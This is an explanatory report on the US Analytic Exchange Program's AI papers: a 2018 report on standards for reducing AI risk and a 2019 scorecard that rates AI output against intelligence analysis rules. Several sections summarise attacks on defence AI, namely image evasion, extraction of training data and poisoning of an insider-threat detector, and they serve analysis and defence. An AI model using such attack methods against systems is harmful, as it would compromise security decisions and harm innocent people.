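# The AI reports of the US Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program

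## Who runs the programme, who writes its papers, and what they cover

The Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program (AEP) is a US government programme in which small teams of government analysts and people from outside government write unclassified, publicly available papers on national and homeland security. The Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A) at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the programme on behalf of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. DHS and ODNI set up the programme in 2012, according to the government technology news outlet MeriTalk (2024).

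Most of the programme's topics fall outside AI. Teams have studied undersea communications, virtual currencies, threats to pharmaceutical supply chains and the cybersecurity of ports. In 2018, a team dedicated to AI wrote a report on standards for reducing the risks of AI. A follow-up in 2019 produced a scorecard for judging AI systems.

### From topic to summit

DHS chooses the topics before it fills the teams, and it starts looking for topic ideas about a year ahead. ASIS (2018), an association of security professionals, announced that DHS would seek ideas for the 2019 round in June 2018, a month before the 2018 teams were due to present their work. People apply to join a team once the topics are public. For the 2018 round, private-sector applicants had until 10 November 2017 and government applicants had a week longer, according to *The Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program Shows how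 PPPs Should Work* (Lindholm, 2017), a commentary for the American Security Project, a Washington think tank.

The teams then work together for about six months. Lindholm gave that figure in 2017 and DHS (2024) gave it again, so the length of a cycle seems to have changed little.

*AI Using Standards to Mitigate Risks* (Cantos, Daniel, Mason and colleagues, 2018) describes how the 2018 AI team worked. The team members first reviewed the literature, partly to avoid repeating existing work. They then drew up "customer personas", imagined profiles of likely readers, to decide what would be most useful to write. This led them to narrow the subject to decision support systems, software that gives a person information or a recommendation but leaves the decision to that person. They chose these systems because the defence sector uses so many of them. They then picked experts, agreed on questions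 about the technology and about standards, and interviewed people from 19 organisations, seven public and twelve from the private sector and academia.

A paper made this way combines reading and expert opinion. The 2018 team ran no experiments and audited no AI system, which is unsurprising given that its members had half a year and worked for other employers.

Each round ends with a summit where the teams present their results. The 2018 summit was scheduled for 26 July in McLean, Virginia. By 2024 the summit was virtual and ran over two days in September. Senior officials from I&A and ODNI opened the first day, when the new teams presented. Teams continuing research from earlier years presented on the second day.

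A team can ask to stay for another cycle and look at its topic from a different angle, which the programme calls Phase Two. The only such team in 2018 was "Going Dark", but by 2024 there were also Phase III teams. Among the AI papers, the 2019 scorecard came out of a second phase.

### Size and the planned expansion

Lindholm counted 12 projects in 2017. ASIS reported nine teams with 110 participants for 2018. The participants came from the intelligence agencies, other federal bodies, state and local governments, the private sector, and fusion centres, offices where federal, state and local authorities share information about threats. MeriTalk reported that the programme had 60 participants from government and 64 from the private sector in 2024. It had seven new teams and four returning ones that year. The government members came from 17 organisations, including the FBI, the National Security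 Agency and the Department of Transportation. The private members included people from Amazon, Meta, Citi and The Walt Disney Company.

The programme has stayed small. Headcount rose by 14 between 2018 and 2024, and teams averaged about a dozen members in both years.

Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, announced at the Intelligence & National Security Summit in August 2024 that the programme would grow. The first phase was to widen the scale and scope of the existing unclassified exchange. Meanwhile, ODNI would explore exchanges that include classified information, though Haines expected this to take some time (Brooks, 2024, *How Intel Agencies Are Building Closer Industry Partnerships*). ODNI had also set up an Office of Partnership Engagement to gain access to commercial knowledge about AI, cybersecurity and space, and to train staff in declassifying information for companies.

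Neither MeriTalk nor Brooks mentions a target size or a date. The classified part of the plan would also have changed the programme's purpose. A team with access to secret reporting could use it to test its judgements, but could not publish everything it had relied on. AEP papers are useful to companies and local police forces in large part because they are public.

### The AI topics in date order

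Apart from its papers on deepfakes, which form a separate line of work, the programme has had at least four teams on AI.

The 2018 team's report is titled "Artificial Intelligence – Using Standards to Mitigate Risks". The next team's report, *Artificial Intelligence Phase II* (Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program, 2019), is 35 pages long and covers national security standards for AI.

Two of the seven new topics in 2024 concerned AI. One was the impact of AI on criminal and illicit activities. Abacode (2024), a cybersecurity company in Florida, announced that February that its chief technology officer, Jeremy Rasmussen, had joined the team working on this topic. Rasmussen wanted to cover both attack and defence. Attackers can use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and can poison language models by corrupting their training data so that they later make errors. Defenders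 can use AI to detect, prevent and respond to attacks. This was one member's expectation near the start of the work, and the team's eventual focus may have been different.

The other 2024 topic was the impact of AI on what the programme called "traditional" human analysis. The new 2024 teams, including these two, were to present their findings on 17 September.

In 2018 and 2019 the teams studied how the government could come to trust an AI system it planned to use. By 2024 they were studying how AI was affecting crime and the analyst's own job, which are questions about a technology already in wide use.

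### The 2018 team and the disclaimer

The last pages of the 2018 report list nine team members and their employers. Three worked for the government, one each at DHS, the Defense Intelligence Agency (the Pentagon's intelligence service) and Customs and Border Protection (the border agency within DHS). The list gives only a first name and an initial for these three, so an outside reader cannot look up their expertise.

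The six others came from a mixed set of organisations:

| Employer | What it did |
|---|---|
| FireEye | Cybersecurity |
| Terbium Labs | Monitoring of the dark web for stolen data |
| Guidepost Solutions | Investigations, compliance and security consulting |
| Hillard Heintze | Security consulting |
| RAND Corporation | Nonprofit policy research |
| National Black Leadership Commission on AIDS | Health advocacy |

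Outsiders therefore outnumbered officials two to one, whereas the programme as a whole had nearly equal numbers of each in 2024. The officials probably still had a good deal of say over the direction of the work, because the two members listed as "co-champions" were the ones from DHS and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The team was strong on security and risk consulting, but none of its members came from a company whose main business was developing AI. This is a real gap in a paper about the standards that AI developers ought to meet. Cantos and colleagues partly filled it by interviewing people in hardware, computer vision, technology development and standards work, among other fields. But they don't name their interviewees, so a reader cannot tell which developers they heard from, if any. Interviewees also have less influence than co-authors, because they do not see the draft and cannot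 object that a proposed standard would be impossible to test.

According to a disclaimer on the report's final page, the document is for educational and informational purposes, and its views "do not necessarily state or reflect" those of the US government or the programme's partners. Nobody may use these views to advertise or endorse a product. All the report's judgements are based on unclassified sources.

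A paper that DHS officials worked on and a DHS programme published is therefore still not DHS policy, and an agency that ignores its recommendations breaks no rule. FireEye and RAND also did not commit themselves to anything when their employees joined the team. Someone who cites the report as "the US government's position on AI standards" is wrong, and a company that claims to satisfy it has not met an official standard. Any authority the paper has comes from the quality of its argument. Its reliance on open sources helps, since a sceptical reader can check the footnotes.

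### What mixed authorship offers, and what it costs

The main argument for writing papers in mixed teams is that they give the government access to private-sector expertise. Haines said the private sector has skills and knowledge in some key fields that "we don't have access to in the government". AI is an obvious example, because companies build most of the leading systems. A joint team gives government analysts some of that knowledge without a procurement contract or a formal inquiry, and it shows company staff how analysts work and what worries them.

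A second benefit is buy-in, because members can take the results back to their employers. Lindholm expected the 2017 teams to do that with their companies, agencies and industries. This ought to matter a great deal for a paper on standards, since a voluntary standard works only if people adopt it. The benefit is limited by who the members are, though. The 2018 AI team had colleagues to persuade in security consulting and policy research, but none in the AI companies whose products the standards would cover.

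Few assessments of the programme have been published, and the most direct one, a commentary by Lindholm, is friendly. It holds the AEP up as a model of public-private partnership in a field where security clearances, proprietary data and legal barriers make such partnerships hard to run. It lists results from the 2017 round: a tabletop exercise that had already found several uses, recommendations for communicating with the public during evacuations other than for hurricanes, and a proposed framework for identifying who was behind a cyberattack from unclassified data. These results show that the teams produced usable work, but they are weaker evidence that anyone acted on it, which would have been hard to know when Lindholm was writing, about a week after the summit. Lindholm was also not a wholly detached observer, since a working group at the American Security Project had grown out of the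 AEP's pilot.

Research on similar programmes is more critical. Kathleen Vogel of the University of Maryland and Beverly Tyler of North Carolina State University used interviews, reports and journal articles to compare five collaborations between US intelligence agencies and outside partners. *Study* (2019), NC State's press release on their work, names only one of the five, the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a partnership between NC State and the National Security Agency. The findings therefore apply to the AEP by analogy at best. The laboratory had also supported much of the research.

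Vogel and Tyler found all five programmes valuable but none ideal. Mistrust, poor information sharing and divisions between institutions hindered them. Such programmes were especially vulnerable to budget cuts, and those that tried to combine more disciplines were less likely to survive. Factors that helped included high-level support, long-term commitment from the organisations involved, and open communication with the intelligence offices meant to use the results.

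The AEP looks uneven against that list. It had high-level support in 2024, when the Director of National Intelligence promoted it in a keynote speech. Long-term commitment is harder to see, because the programme forms most of its teams afresh each year. Members are volunteers who work for other employers, and most teams have no further duty to the subject after their six months end, so nobody is responsible for fixing a recommendation that later proves unworkable. Phase Two is a partial remedy, but it depends on a team asking to continue.

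The lack of binding power is a more ambiguous limit. A good recommendation can go unread, but the lack of binding power may also make the collaboration possible, because a company's lawyers would examine an employee's role much more closely if the document could later constrain the company. This trade-off seems reasonable for a first paper on AI standards in 2018, when the team mainly wanted to start a dialogue, but it would be a poor one for any paper meant to settle what an agency must do before it uses an AI system.

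### The programme since 2024

The 2024 round is the last one that public announcements confirm. It is unclear whether the programme ran in 2025 or 2026, or whether the expansion Haines announced took place.

The programme's sponsor, ODNI, has shrunk in the meantime. *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the acting intelligence chief, Bill Pulte, announced the cut on 28 July 2026, with a fifth and "near final" round of terminations under way that day. Vogel and Tyler found that this is the sort of pressure collaborative programmes are most exposed to. The cut does not show that the AEP has closed, since I&A, which runs it day to day, belongs to a different department.

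## The 2018 report on standards for AI risk

The 2018 AI team wanted to "start a dialogue" on standards that would reduce the risks of AI without slowing its development in the United States. Its report, *AI Using Standards to Mitigate Risks*, draws on the literature review and the interviews at 19 organisations. The team did not say which conclusions came from the interviews or where interviewees disagreed, so readers have to judge the argument on its merits.

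The report covers only decision support systems. The team describes a loop in which the software learns from what a person enters, and the person uses the information it returns to make better decisions. But if an analyst accepts a wrong recommendation and the software learns from that choice, the software becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

### The risk cycle

The team defined risk as a function of how likely a threat is to exploit a weakness and how much harm would follow. It took this definition from a 2012 guide by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards.

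The report arranges five terms in a circle. Assets are the things worth protecting. Threats compromise assets by exploiting vulnerabilities, and vulnerabilities create risks. Controls reduce the risks and so protect the assets. In the team's AI example, the asset is training data, the examples from which a system learns. The threat is an attacker who feeds malicious data to the system. The system is vulnerable because its designers built it for a narrow purpose and did not test its algorithms under pressure. The risk is that people rely on decisions whose reasoning nobody can inspect. The control is a "standardized architecture" that protects the training data.

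The last step is the weakest. A common architecture could include rules on who may change the training data, which would help against this attack, but the team did not describe any. A common design may also let an attacker who finds a way into one system reuse it on others. The example also conflates corrupted training data with opacity, though either can occur without the other. Opacity matters here mainly because it makes the corruption harder to notice.

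### Three attacks on defence systems

The team wrote three scenarios to show how an adversary might attack AI in the defence sector.

In the first, an attacker fools an image recognition system by changing its visual input. Researchers had already put stickers on a stop sign that made a vehicle's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The report's military equivalent is a system that mistakes friendly forces for enemy combatants.

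In the second scenario, a language assistant helps soldiers plan missions and allocate resources. Such a system can memorise parts of its training data. An attacker with access to the source code could use search algorithms to recover that data, which might include information that normally requires a security clearance.

The third is about a system that looks for insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak secrets. It learns normal behaviour from login times, USB use, file browsing and web access, and flags people who deviate from it. An attacker who poisons the training data can make the system flag innocent employees or overlook a real spy.

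Each scenario cites published research on the type of attack involved, so the attacks were technically plausible in 2018. But the report includes no case of an adversary using one against a military system in service, and is therefore little help in estimating likelihood, which is half of the team's definition of risk. The team also wrote that the barrier to entry for non-state actors is "effectively zero". That may be fair for downloading AI tools, but it is not true of the insider-threat scenario, where the attacker needs some way to influence an agency's internal logs.

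### Five types of standard

The team used the word "standard" broadly, to include legal and moral norms as well as technical specifications. It sorted standards into five types and suggested how each could reduce the risk from an adversary.

| Type of standard | What it covers | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic and research | The quality of analysis, and whether people can inspect the algorithm | Faulty reasoning that nobody notices; misplaced trust in the system's inputs and outputs |
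| Legal and regulatory | Oversight, privacy and consent | Uncertainty over who is liable for a mistake |
| Moral and ethical | Failsafes against actions that break a moral norm | Immoral behaviour by a system that an adversary has infiltrated |
| Technical and industry | Performance on the task, such as a low number of false positives | Successful deception by an adversary |
| Data and information security | The protection, sharing and use of data | Manipulation of training data; attackers learning how the system works |

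The team called this a sampling of relevant standards, and some rows are more convincing than others. Data security standards apply directly to the poisoned detector, and technical standards could require tests against altered images. Legal standards are less closely linked to the threat, because clear liability gives a developer a reason to be careful but does not stop a foreign intelligence service. Moral standards have a different weakness, which is that an adversary who has taken control of a system may be able to switch off its failsafes.

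The report also lists existing measures that agencies could build on. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks supported by companies and universities, measured how long it took to train a model. The SpaceNet challenges tested software that picks out features in satellite images, and a NIST programme measured the accuracy and speed of face recognition. As the report describes them, all three measure performance under ordinary conditions, whereas its scenarios involve deliberate attacks. A face recognition system could do well in the NIST test and still fail against someone wearing an accessory designed to fool it. The team also suggested updating ICD 203, the rules for written intelligence analysis, an idea the 2019 team took up.

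### The four recommendations

The report groups its main recommendations under standards, people, data and algorithms.

The team recommended that standards be flexible enough to keep pace with innovation and focus on widely used applications with specific risks. Standards should also balance standardised testing against rapid development with users, and they need support from both agencies and companies. The team also recommended public-private partnerships, education for users and a common vocabulary. It called for more work on where to keep a human in the loop in AI weapons, although weapons were outside the scope of its study, which covered decision support systems.

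The data recommendations are more specific. Because companies often refuse to share proprietary data, the team proposed incentives for cooperation and an open data ecosystem with standards for structure and labelling. It also advised paying more attention to how people collect and label data than to end products, which is sensible because attackers can poison data at both stages. However, openness makes poisoning easier. The team warned that attackers who work out which dataset a developer used can insert corrupt data into it, but it did not explain how an open ecosystem would guard against this.

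For algorithms, the team proposed an "illities" test, which covers reliability, accountability, maintainability, functionality, fragility, vulnerability, and how easily engineers can debug the algorithm and develop it further. The report gives no way to measure any of these, so the test is in effect a checklist. The report also doesn't name an agency to carry out any of its four recommendations.

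### Applying the decision guide to the insider-threat detector

The report ends with a six-step guide for choosing a standard. The team did not work through an example, but its insider-threat detector is a good one. Suppose an agency with 10,000 employees is considering buying the detector.

1. *Determine the security context.* The detector protects secrets from espionage, so a failure could directly harm national security.
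2. *Identify the type of AI.* It recognises patterns and flags unusual behaviour. An investigator decides what to do about each flag, which makes it a decision support system.
3. *Identify the risks.* A spy could change their behaviour gradually while the system is still learning, so that it comes to treat large file downloads as normal. Someone with access to the logs could alter them directly.
4. *Choose metrics.* The agency could measure the share of insiders the detector catches, the number of innocent employees it flags, and how far both figures move when testers poison the data on purpose.
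5. *Choose a type of standard.* Data security standards would restrict who can edit the logs. A technical standard would set the tests the detector has to pass.
6. *Identify limitations.* Restricting access to the logs does nothing about a spy whose ordinary work already generates misleading data. The agency would also have to consider whether the standard slows development.

The guide is useful up to this point. An agency that follows it has to think about an attacker before buying anything and, in the last step, look for ways to defeat its own standard. Someone who had read only the vendor's accuracy figures might do neither.

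The problem is in step 4. Suppose five of the 10,000 employees are spies, and the detector catches four of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Investigators receive about 104 names, including the four spies. The detector has classified about 99% of staff correctly, but one that never flagged anyone would be 99.95% accurate. If an attacker then poisons the data so that the detector catches only two spies, the share of spies it catches falls from 80% to 40%, but its overall accuracy drops by only 0.02 percentage points.

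An agency that picked overall accuracy as its metric could therefore complete all six steps and still miss the attack. One of the guide's questions is how an agency would know that its system was working properly, but the guide has no rule for choosing between metrics and no minimum score. Two agencies could both comply with it and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

The team could reasonably defend leaving out a single pass mark. It offered the guide as "one starting point for discussion", and a pass mark that suits an insider-threat detector would make no sense for a mission-planning assistant. But a general guide can still set rules for choosing a pass mark. For example, it could require the agency to fix the mark before testing begins and to name the person who approves it. The discussion section just before the guide also leaves open whether the developer or the user should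 define performance standards. Until someone settles that, a vendor and an agency can each assume that the other will define them.

### Transparency and secrecy

The report recommends both transparency and secrecy for the same systems. Its analytic standards would open algorithms to inspection so that people can find faulty reasoning and decide how much to trust a result. Its data security standards would limit "information about how an AI system works to appropriate people", because that information helps an attacker.

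The team acknowledged the problem just before the decision guide. It wrote that making transparency standard for all AI applications would defeat many national and homeland security goals, given how sensitive the information is. It then asked, but did not answer, how much explanation a particular function needs and how the government could share information without informing adversaries.

Limiting who can see how a system works resolves part of the conflict. An agency can let its own testers inspect a model without publishing it. This works for the image recognition system, where the attacker is outside the organisation, but less well for the insider-threat detector, where the attacker is an employee. An investigator needs to know why the software flagged someone, such as a burst of file downloads at night. If that explanation circulates among staff, a spy can learn to download files slowly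 and during the day. The agency therefore has to decide which employees may see the explanations, and those it trusts most may also be able to do the most damage.

### The same attacks in current guidance

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), US guidance published by NIST, covers these attacks in far more detail and classifies attacks on AI and the defences against them. The 2018 scenarios match three of its categories: evasion, privacy attacks and poisoning. It also distinguishes poisoning that degrades a whole system from poisoning aimed at particular cases, which is the kind a spy would want. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers have demonstrated such methods under real-world conditions, so the threat is less hypothetical than it was in 2018.

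A later guide from the US Department of Defense to managing AI cybersecurity risk, DoD (2025), connects attacks with specific security measures. For example, it recommends protecting the training environment against poisoning with access limits, cryptography and monitoring, and lists the individual controls. These controls are part of a binding process in which a designated official must decide whether to accept the remaining risk and authorise a Defense Department system before it can operate. The 2018 guide does not assign this decision to anyone.

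NIST (2026) is preparing something similar for a wider range of organisations. Its January discussion draft links individual controls to individual attacks. Giving users only the access they need, for example, is a defence against data poisoning. NIST planned to publish a fuller draft by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, but in October 2026 the project page still offered the January draft. The page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

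These documents address the transparency problem by controlling who can see information about a model. DoD wants model development to be transparent to the authorising official, but it treats an attacker's discovery of the model's type as a threat. NIST proposes extra protection against leaks of information about a model, because an attacker who knows more about the model can extract more from it.

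There are still no general thresholds. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend a level of acceptable risk, since that depends on the use. DoD sees "no one-size-fits-all answer" to which criteria are sufficient, and NIST's draft expects each organisation to define the quality metrics a model must meet before deployment. The 2018 team's failure to set numbers therefore looks less like an oversight, and its bigger omission was a process for setting them. Better guidance has not solved the technical problem either. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) quotes an assessment that "the number and power of attacks are greater than the available mitigation techniques".

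### Who cited the report

The report's clearest route into federal policy was through NIST. A February 2019 executive order directed NIST to write a plan for the government's involvement in AI standards, and NIST asked for information that May. DHS responded by submitting the 2018 report itself, which was slightly odd given the report's disclaimer.

NIST cited the report in the July 2019 draft of *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), in a text box on agencies that were working out their needs for standards. NIST first credits the Department of Transportation and the Food and Drug Administration with proposing a path forward, then gives the AEP report one sentence, which quotes its aim of starting a dialogue. Footnote 24 misprints the report's title as "ai Usining utandards to mitigate risks". Ponikvar (2019), a DHS commenter, pointed out the typo eight days later in *Comment Template for Draft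 Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards*. The final version of NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), dated 9 August, keeps the sentence, with the title corrected and the footnote renumbered as 41.

The report's influence on the plan is much harder to show. The main text of the plan does not use the risk cycle, the five types of standard or the decision guide. It also defines standards more narrowly, as documents that a recognised body has approved by consensus, and treats ethical and governance standards as a separate, non-technical group. The closest match is in the plan's list of desirable characteristics. Both documents call for flexible standards that keep pace with innovation, and both use the phrase "specific risks and impacts" when discussing where to focus. NIST may have borrowed this from the report, but it credited no source for the list, and other contributors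 asked for similar things. The engineering association IEEE, for instance, wanted standards processes to be "nimble".

Ponikvar's comments are easier to trace. One proposed a new step for agencies, "Identify the appropriate level of engagement", and the final plan includes it in those words. This line edit was DHS's most visible influence on the plan. NIST did not adopt other suggestions from the same list, such as deleting two appendices.

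Outside government, the Center for Data Innovation (2019), a Washington think tank, cited the report in its response to NIST, but only to support one sentence, which said that defence agencies will rely on standards to make sure their AI poses no national security risk. It did not use the report to support its main argument, that technical standards should come before rules on oversight. NIST reprinted a long passage from this response in its plan, but the passage ends shortly before the sentence that cites the report. NISO's *Federal AI Standards Resources* (2019), a reading list from a standards organisation for the information industry, listed the report first, with a short quotation and no assessment.

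These citations show that people working on AI standards knew about the report within a year. None engages with its reasoning or mentions an agency that had used the decision guide. It is unclear whether anyone has published a detailed criticism of the report.

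## The 2019 scorecard for judging AI output

The 2018 report sorted standards into five types without choosing among them. The follow-up team proposed holding the output of AI systems to the standards that US intelligence agencies already apply to their human analysts' written work. It turned those standards into a checklist, the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST).

In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) credit six people with the Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program's 2019 report. At least two of them, Chandra Pauline Daniel and Alisa Paige Mason, had also worked on the 2018 report. Members of the team also described their proposal in two conference papers, which the account below follows. Blasch, Sung and colleagues (2019) argued for the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards*.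 Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021) set out the scorecard and tried it on three tools in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*.

Since the 2018 report, the team's main worry had shifted from adversaries to analysts being unable to see how a system reached its result. Blasch and colleagues called reliance on such "black boxes" in national security "potentially disastrous". They also narrowed their focus, mostly to software that processes language. Analysts have far more text than they can read, so they have good reason to use software that sorts and summarises it. But the paper warned that programs which summarise several documents at once give inconsistent results, and it advised users to check the sources.

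### The rules for human analysts

The standards come from Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which all US intelligence agencies must follow. Under the current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards for handling evidence and argument, and these nine are the ones the scorecard uses.

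Congress required standards of this kind after two intelligence failures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. A 2004 law required ODNI to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence was objective and followed "proper analytic tradecraft". ODNI issued the first ICD 203 in 2007. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), a paper by a government analyst on a fellowship at Harvard, describes this history.

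ODNI replaced that version in January 2015 and has since made two technical amendments. One, from December 2022, strengthened the position of the ombuds, the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. The other requires annual training in the standards and probably dates from June 2023, when the Director of National Intelligence reapproved them, according to the government web page *IC Analytic Standards*. Neither amendment changed the nine standards or added anything about AI.

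McMahon wanted ODNI to add a clause on generative AI requiring analysts to rely on their own judgement and be able to explain their reasoning. ODNI does not appear to have done so. It put its AI rules in a separate directive, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which requires agencies to design and deploy AI so that staff can adhere to ICD 203 where relevant. This is close to the team's idea, but the duty to meet the standards stays with the analyst, whereas the scorecard rates the system itself.

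### What the nine criteria ask of an AI system

The table combines the descriptions in the two conference papers.

| Criterion | What a good AI system provides |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | Where the training data came from, how people collected and labelled it, and which data most affected a result |
| Uncertainty | How likely a result is, how confident the system is in it, and why |
| Distinguishing | A clear line between the source material and what the system derived from it, with the underlying assumptions stated |
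| Analysis of alternatives | Other results the model considered, so that users can see how it might be wrong |
| Customer relevance | Information that fits the user's task and goes beyond what the user already knows |
| Logical argumentation | An understandable account of how the system reached its result |
| Consistency | A history of its results on a topic, with reasons for any change |
| Accuracy | Clear, checkable judgements, with performance figures and details of how developers keep the model up to date |
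| Visualization | Charts, maps or timelines that clarify the results and the limits of the data |

The uncertainty criterion keeps ICD 203's distinction between likelihood, which is about the event, and confidence, which is about the evidence behind the judgement. Many AI products blur the two. Under ICD 203, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, and analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Blasch and colleagues proposed a template for AI that follows this rule by giving the probability of a result and its sources in one sentence and the confidence in the next.

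Suppose a system estimates a 70% chance that a truck on video is carrying weapons, but it learned from only a handful of pictures of such trucks. In ICD 203's terms, the event is likely but confidence is low. An analyst who sees only "70%" would not know that confidence is low. The 2019 paper points out that many machine-learning methods sort things into categories without measuring uncertainty, so many systems could not provide a confidence level or even a meaningful probability, however well the display was worded.

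The accuracy criterion is less demanding than it sounds. ICD 203 directs analysts to be as accurate as the available information allows, and to write clearly enough for others to check their work. The 2019 paper added performance metrics for AI systems. The 2021 paper mostly describes clear expression, such as giving an absolute probability instead of calling something "more likely", and a system could express every judgment clearly and still be wrong most of the time.

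### Scores and stages of development

Each criterion gets a score of 0 (poor), 1 (fair), 2 (good) or 3 (excellent). A 3 means the system can meet the ICD 203 standard, and a 0 means it provides no information towards meeting it. Blasch and colleagues adapted the criteria from the form DHS uses to evaluate its human analysts.

They illustrated the scale with an imaginary program that sorts reports by topic, gives each topic a title and writes a summary. The program earns a "good" for distinguishing if it states how many reports a summary draws on, links to them, and comes with documents that explain the assumptions behind its data and model. It scores poorly on alternatives if it offers only one set of topics when the data are sparse or noisy enough to support several.

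A low score is also supposed to show developers where to look for the fault. The scorecard links suggested improvements to stages in the development of an AI system, which the 2021 paper groups into three:

- **Data management:** collecting, cleaning and labelling the data.
- **Model building:** training the model and analysing the data with it.
- **Product use:** putting the results in front of people who have decisions to make.

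The 2019 paper had already sorted the nine standards along similar lines. It grouped sourcing, uncertainty and distinguishing under the transformation of data, and alternatives, visualization and relevance under display and decisions. On that reading, developers would need to re-examine their data after a poor sourcing score, but may need only a better interface after a poor visualization score. However, a fault can begin earlier than the stage where it appears. For example, a system may show no alternatives because nobody designed a screen for them, or because the model never computed any.

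### Two tools on the scorecard

The first of the three tools in the 2021 paper, Association of Chats to Tracks (ACT), links chat messages about a site to objects that software is tracking on video. If someone types that a truck has stopped at the gate, ACT tries to find that truck. The third tool, WATCHMAN, is a larger platform for studying a region over several years. It searches more than 30 sources, including documents, social media and emails, and lets each analyst build a custom display.

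| Criterion | ACT | WATCHMAN |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 3 | 3 |
| Uncertainty | 2 | 2 |
| Distinguishing | 1 | 3 |
| Analysis of alternatives | 0 | 3 |
| Customer relevance | 2 | 3 |
| Logical argumentation | 2 | 3 |
| Consistency | 2 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 2 |
| Visualization | 2 | 3 |
| *Sum out of 27 (not in the paper)* | *17* | *25* |

Blasch and colleagues were right not to add up the scores. ACT's scores total 17 despite a zero for alternatives. A tool with eight 2s and a single 1 would also total 17, but it would be a very different product. The authors accepted ACT's zero because someone following events live has little time to weigh options. The same zero would be a serious fault in a tool for forecasting whether a government will fall.

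The paper's second tool, MIDAT, which combines formal reports with chat, also scored poorly on alternatives. The authors wrote that such a score might keep either tool from being deployed, depending on the context and the user. They saw the low score as a reason for developers and users to discuss what the system needs. This is probably the best use of the scorecard, because it shows a specific weakness before anyone has bought the product.

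The eight-point gap between ACT and WATCHMAN is also hard to interpret. Five of the points come from the scores for distinguishing and alternatives, and ACT scores higher on accuracy. The two tools do different jobs, so an agency would rarely have to choose between them.

### How far to trust the scores

The authors called their scoring notional. They drew on published user tests and ran no new ones. WATCHMAN's high marks deserve particular caution because the work cited for the platform includes an earlier paper whose first author, Erik Blasch, is also the scorecard's lead author. The marks may still be right, but an independent rater's would have been more convincing.

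The one-line reasons given for the marks are a bigger problem. WATCHMAN gets a 3 for alternatives because it "provides top 20 assessments". ICD 203 defines analysis of alternatives as a systematic evaluation of different hypotheses, with their assumptions, likelihood or implications. A ranked list may be a good start, but it does not explain why the first entry ranks above the second. WATCHMAN also gets a 3 for logical argumentation because it uses "high-order Bayesian methods", a family of statistical techniques, but naming a technique does not help an analyst follow a particular result.

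Neither tool's accuracy score comes with an error rate. ACT scored a 3 because users can check its matches by eye, which is an advantage but doesn't show that the matches are correct.

Another rater could reasonably have given WATCHMAN a 1 for alternatives. Agencies reduce such disagreements about human analysis by investing in evaluation. *IC Analytic Standards* describes a process in which ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished products, surveys thousands of analysts and managers each year, and reports the results to Congress. The scorecard adopted the criteria but did not provide evaluators to apply them. Blasch and colleagues suggested that a new user could reasonably trust a tool if most of its ratings were "certified", but they did not say who would certify them.

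The scorecard also leaves the end user to decide what performance is acceptable and, like the 2018 decision guide, sets no pass mark. It is still an improvement on the guide, because two agencies looking at the same product would at least ask the same nine questions. But agencies don't have to decide before testing which criteria are essential, so a buyer can excuse a zero afterward.

The nine criteria also barely address the attacks that worried the 2018 team. The sourcing criterion comes closest, since ICD 203 directs analysts to consider whether someone is trying to deceive them. But data poisoning can corrupt a system without changing its screens, explanations or documents, so the system could still get high ratings. The 2019 paper discussed resistance to attack separately, as a matter for operations and monitoring.

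### Do standards for written argument suit a statistical model?

The team had several reasons for thinking so. Analysts build AI results into their assessments, so any gap in the machine's reasoning carries over into their own. ODNI wrote ICD 203 to create trust in analysis, and the agencies had already adopted it, so the team did not have to win support for new principles. The 2019 paper also argued that the standards roughly follow the path of data through an AI system, from collection to display. It added that machines have an advantage in one area, because software can generate many possible futures and estimate the uncertainty of each.

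The analogy works well for sourcing and uncertainty, where a reader needs much the same information whether a person or a program made the judgement. It is weaker for assumptions and logic, because an analyst can write down an assumption, while an image classifier outputs a label and its assumptions lie in its developers' choices about data and design. Blasch and colleagues acknowledged part of this, writing that some of the standards measure what a system can do, while others refer to documents that should come with it or to steps that users and data owners should take. A score therefore covers software, documentation and working practice. That suits a buyer, who has to deal with all three, but it also means that a vendor can raise a score by writing better documentation for the same model.

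For logic, the 2019 paper would accept either a model that people can interpret or an explanation produced afterwards. Such an explanation can be clear and persuasive without matching what the model computed. Human analysts rationalise too, so ICD 203 has never guaranteed that an explanation matches the actual reasoning. But a manager can learn something about how analysts think by questioning them, and it is much less clear what the same questions reveal about a model.

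Language models have made this objection stronger. In 2019 the complaint about AI was that it could not explain its output, but current models produce explanations on request, in the style of a competent analyst. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. It also notes that generative models produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. Such a model could do well on logical argumentation and alternatives, the two criteria where older systems struggled, without being more reliable.

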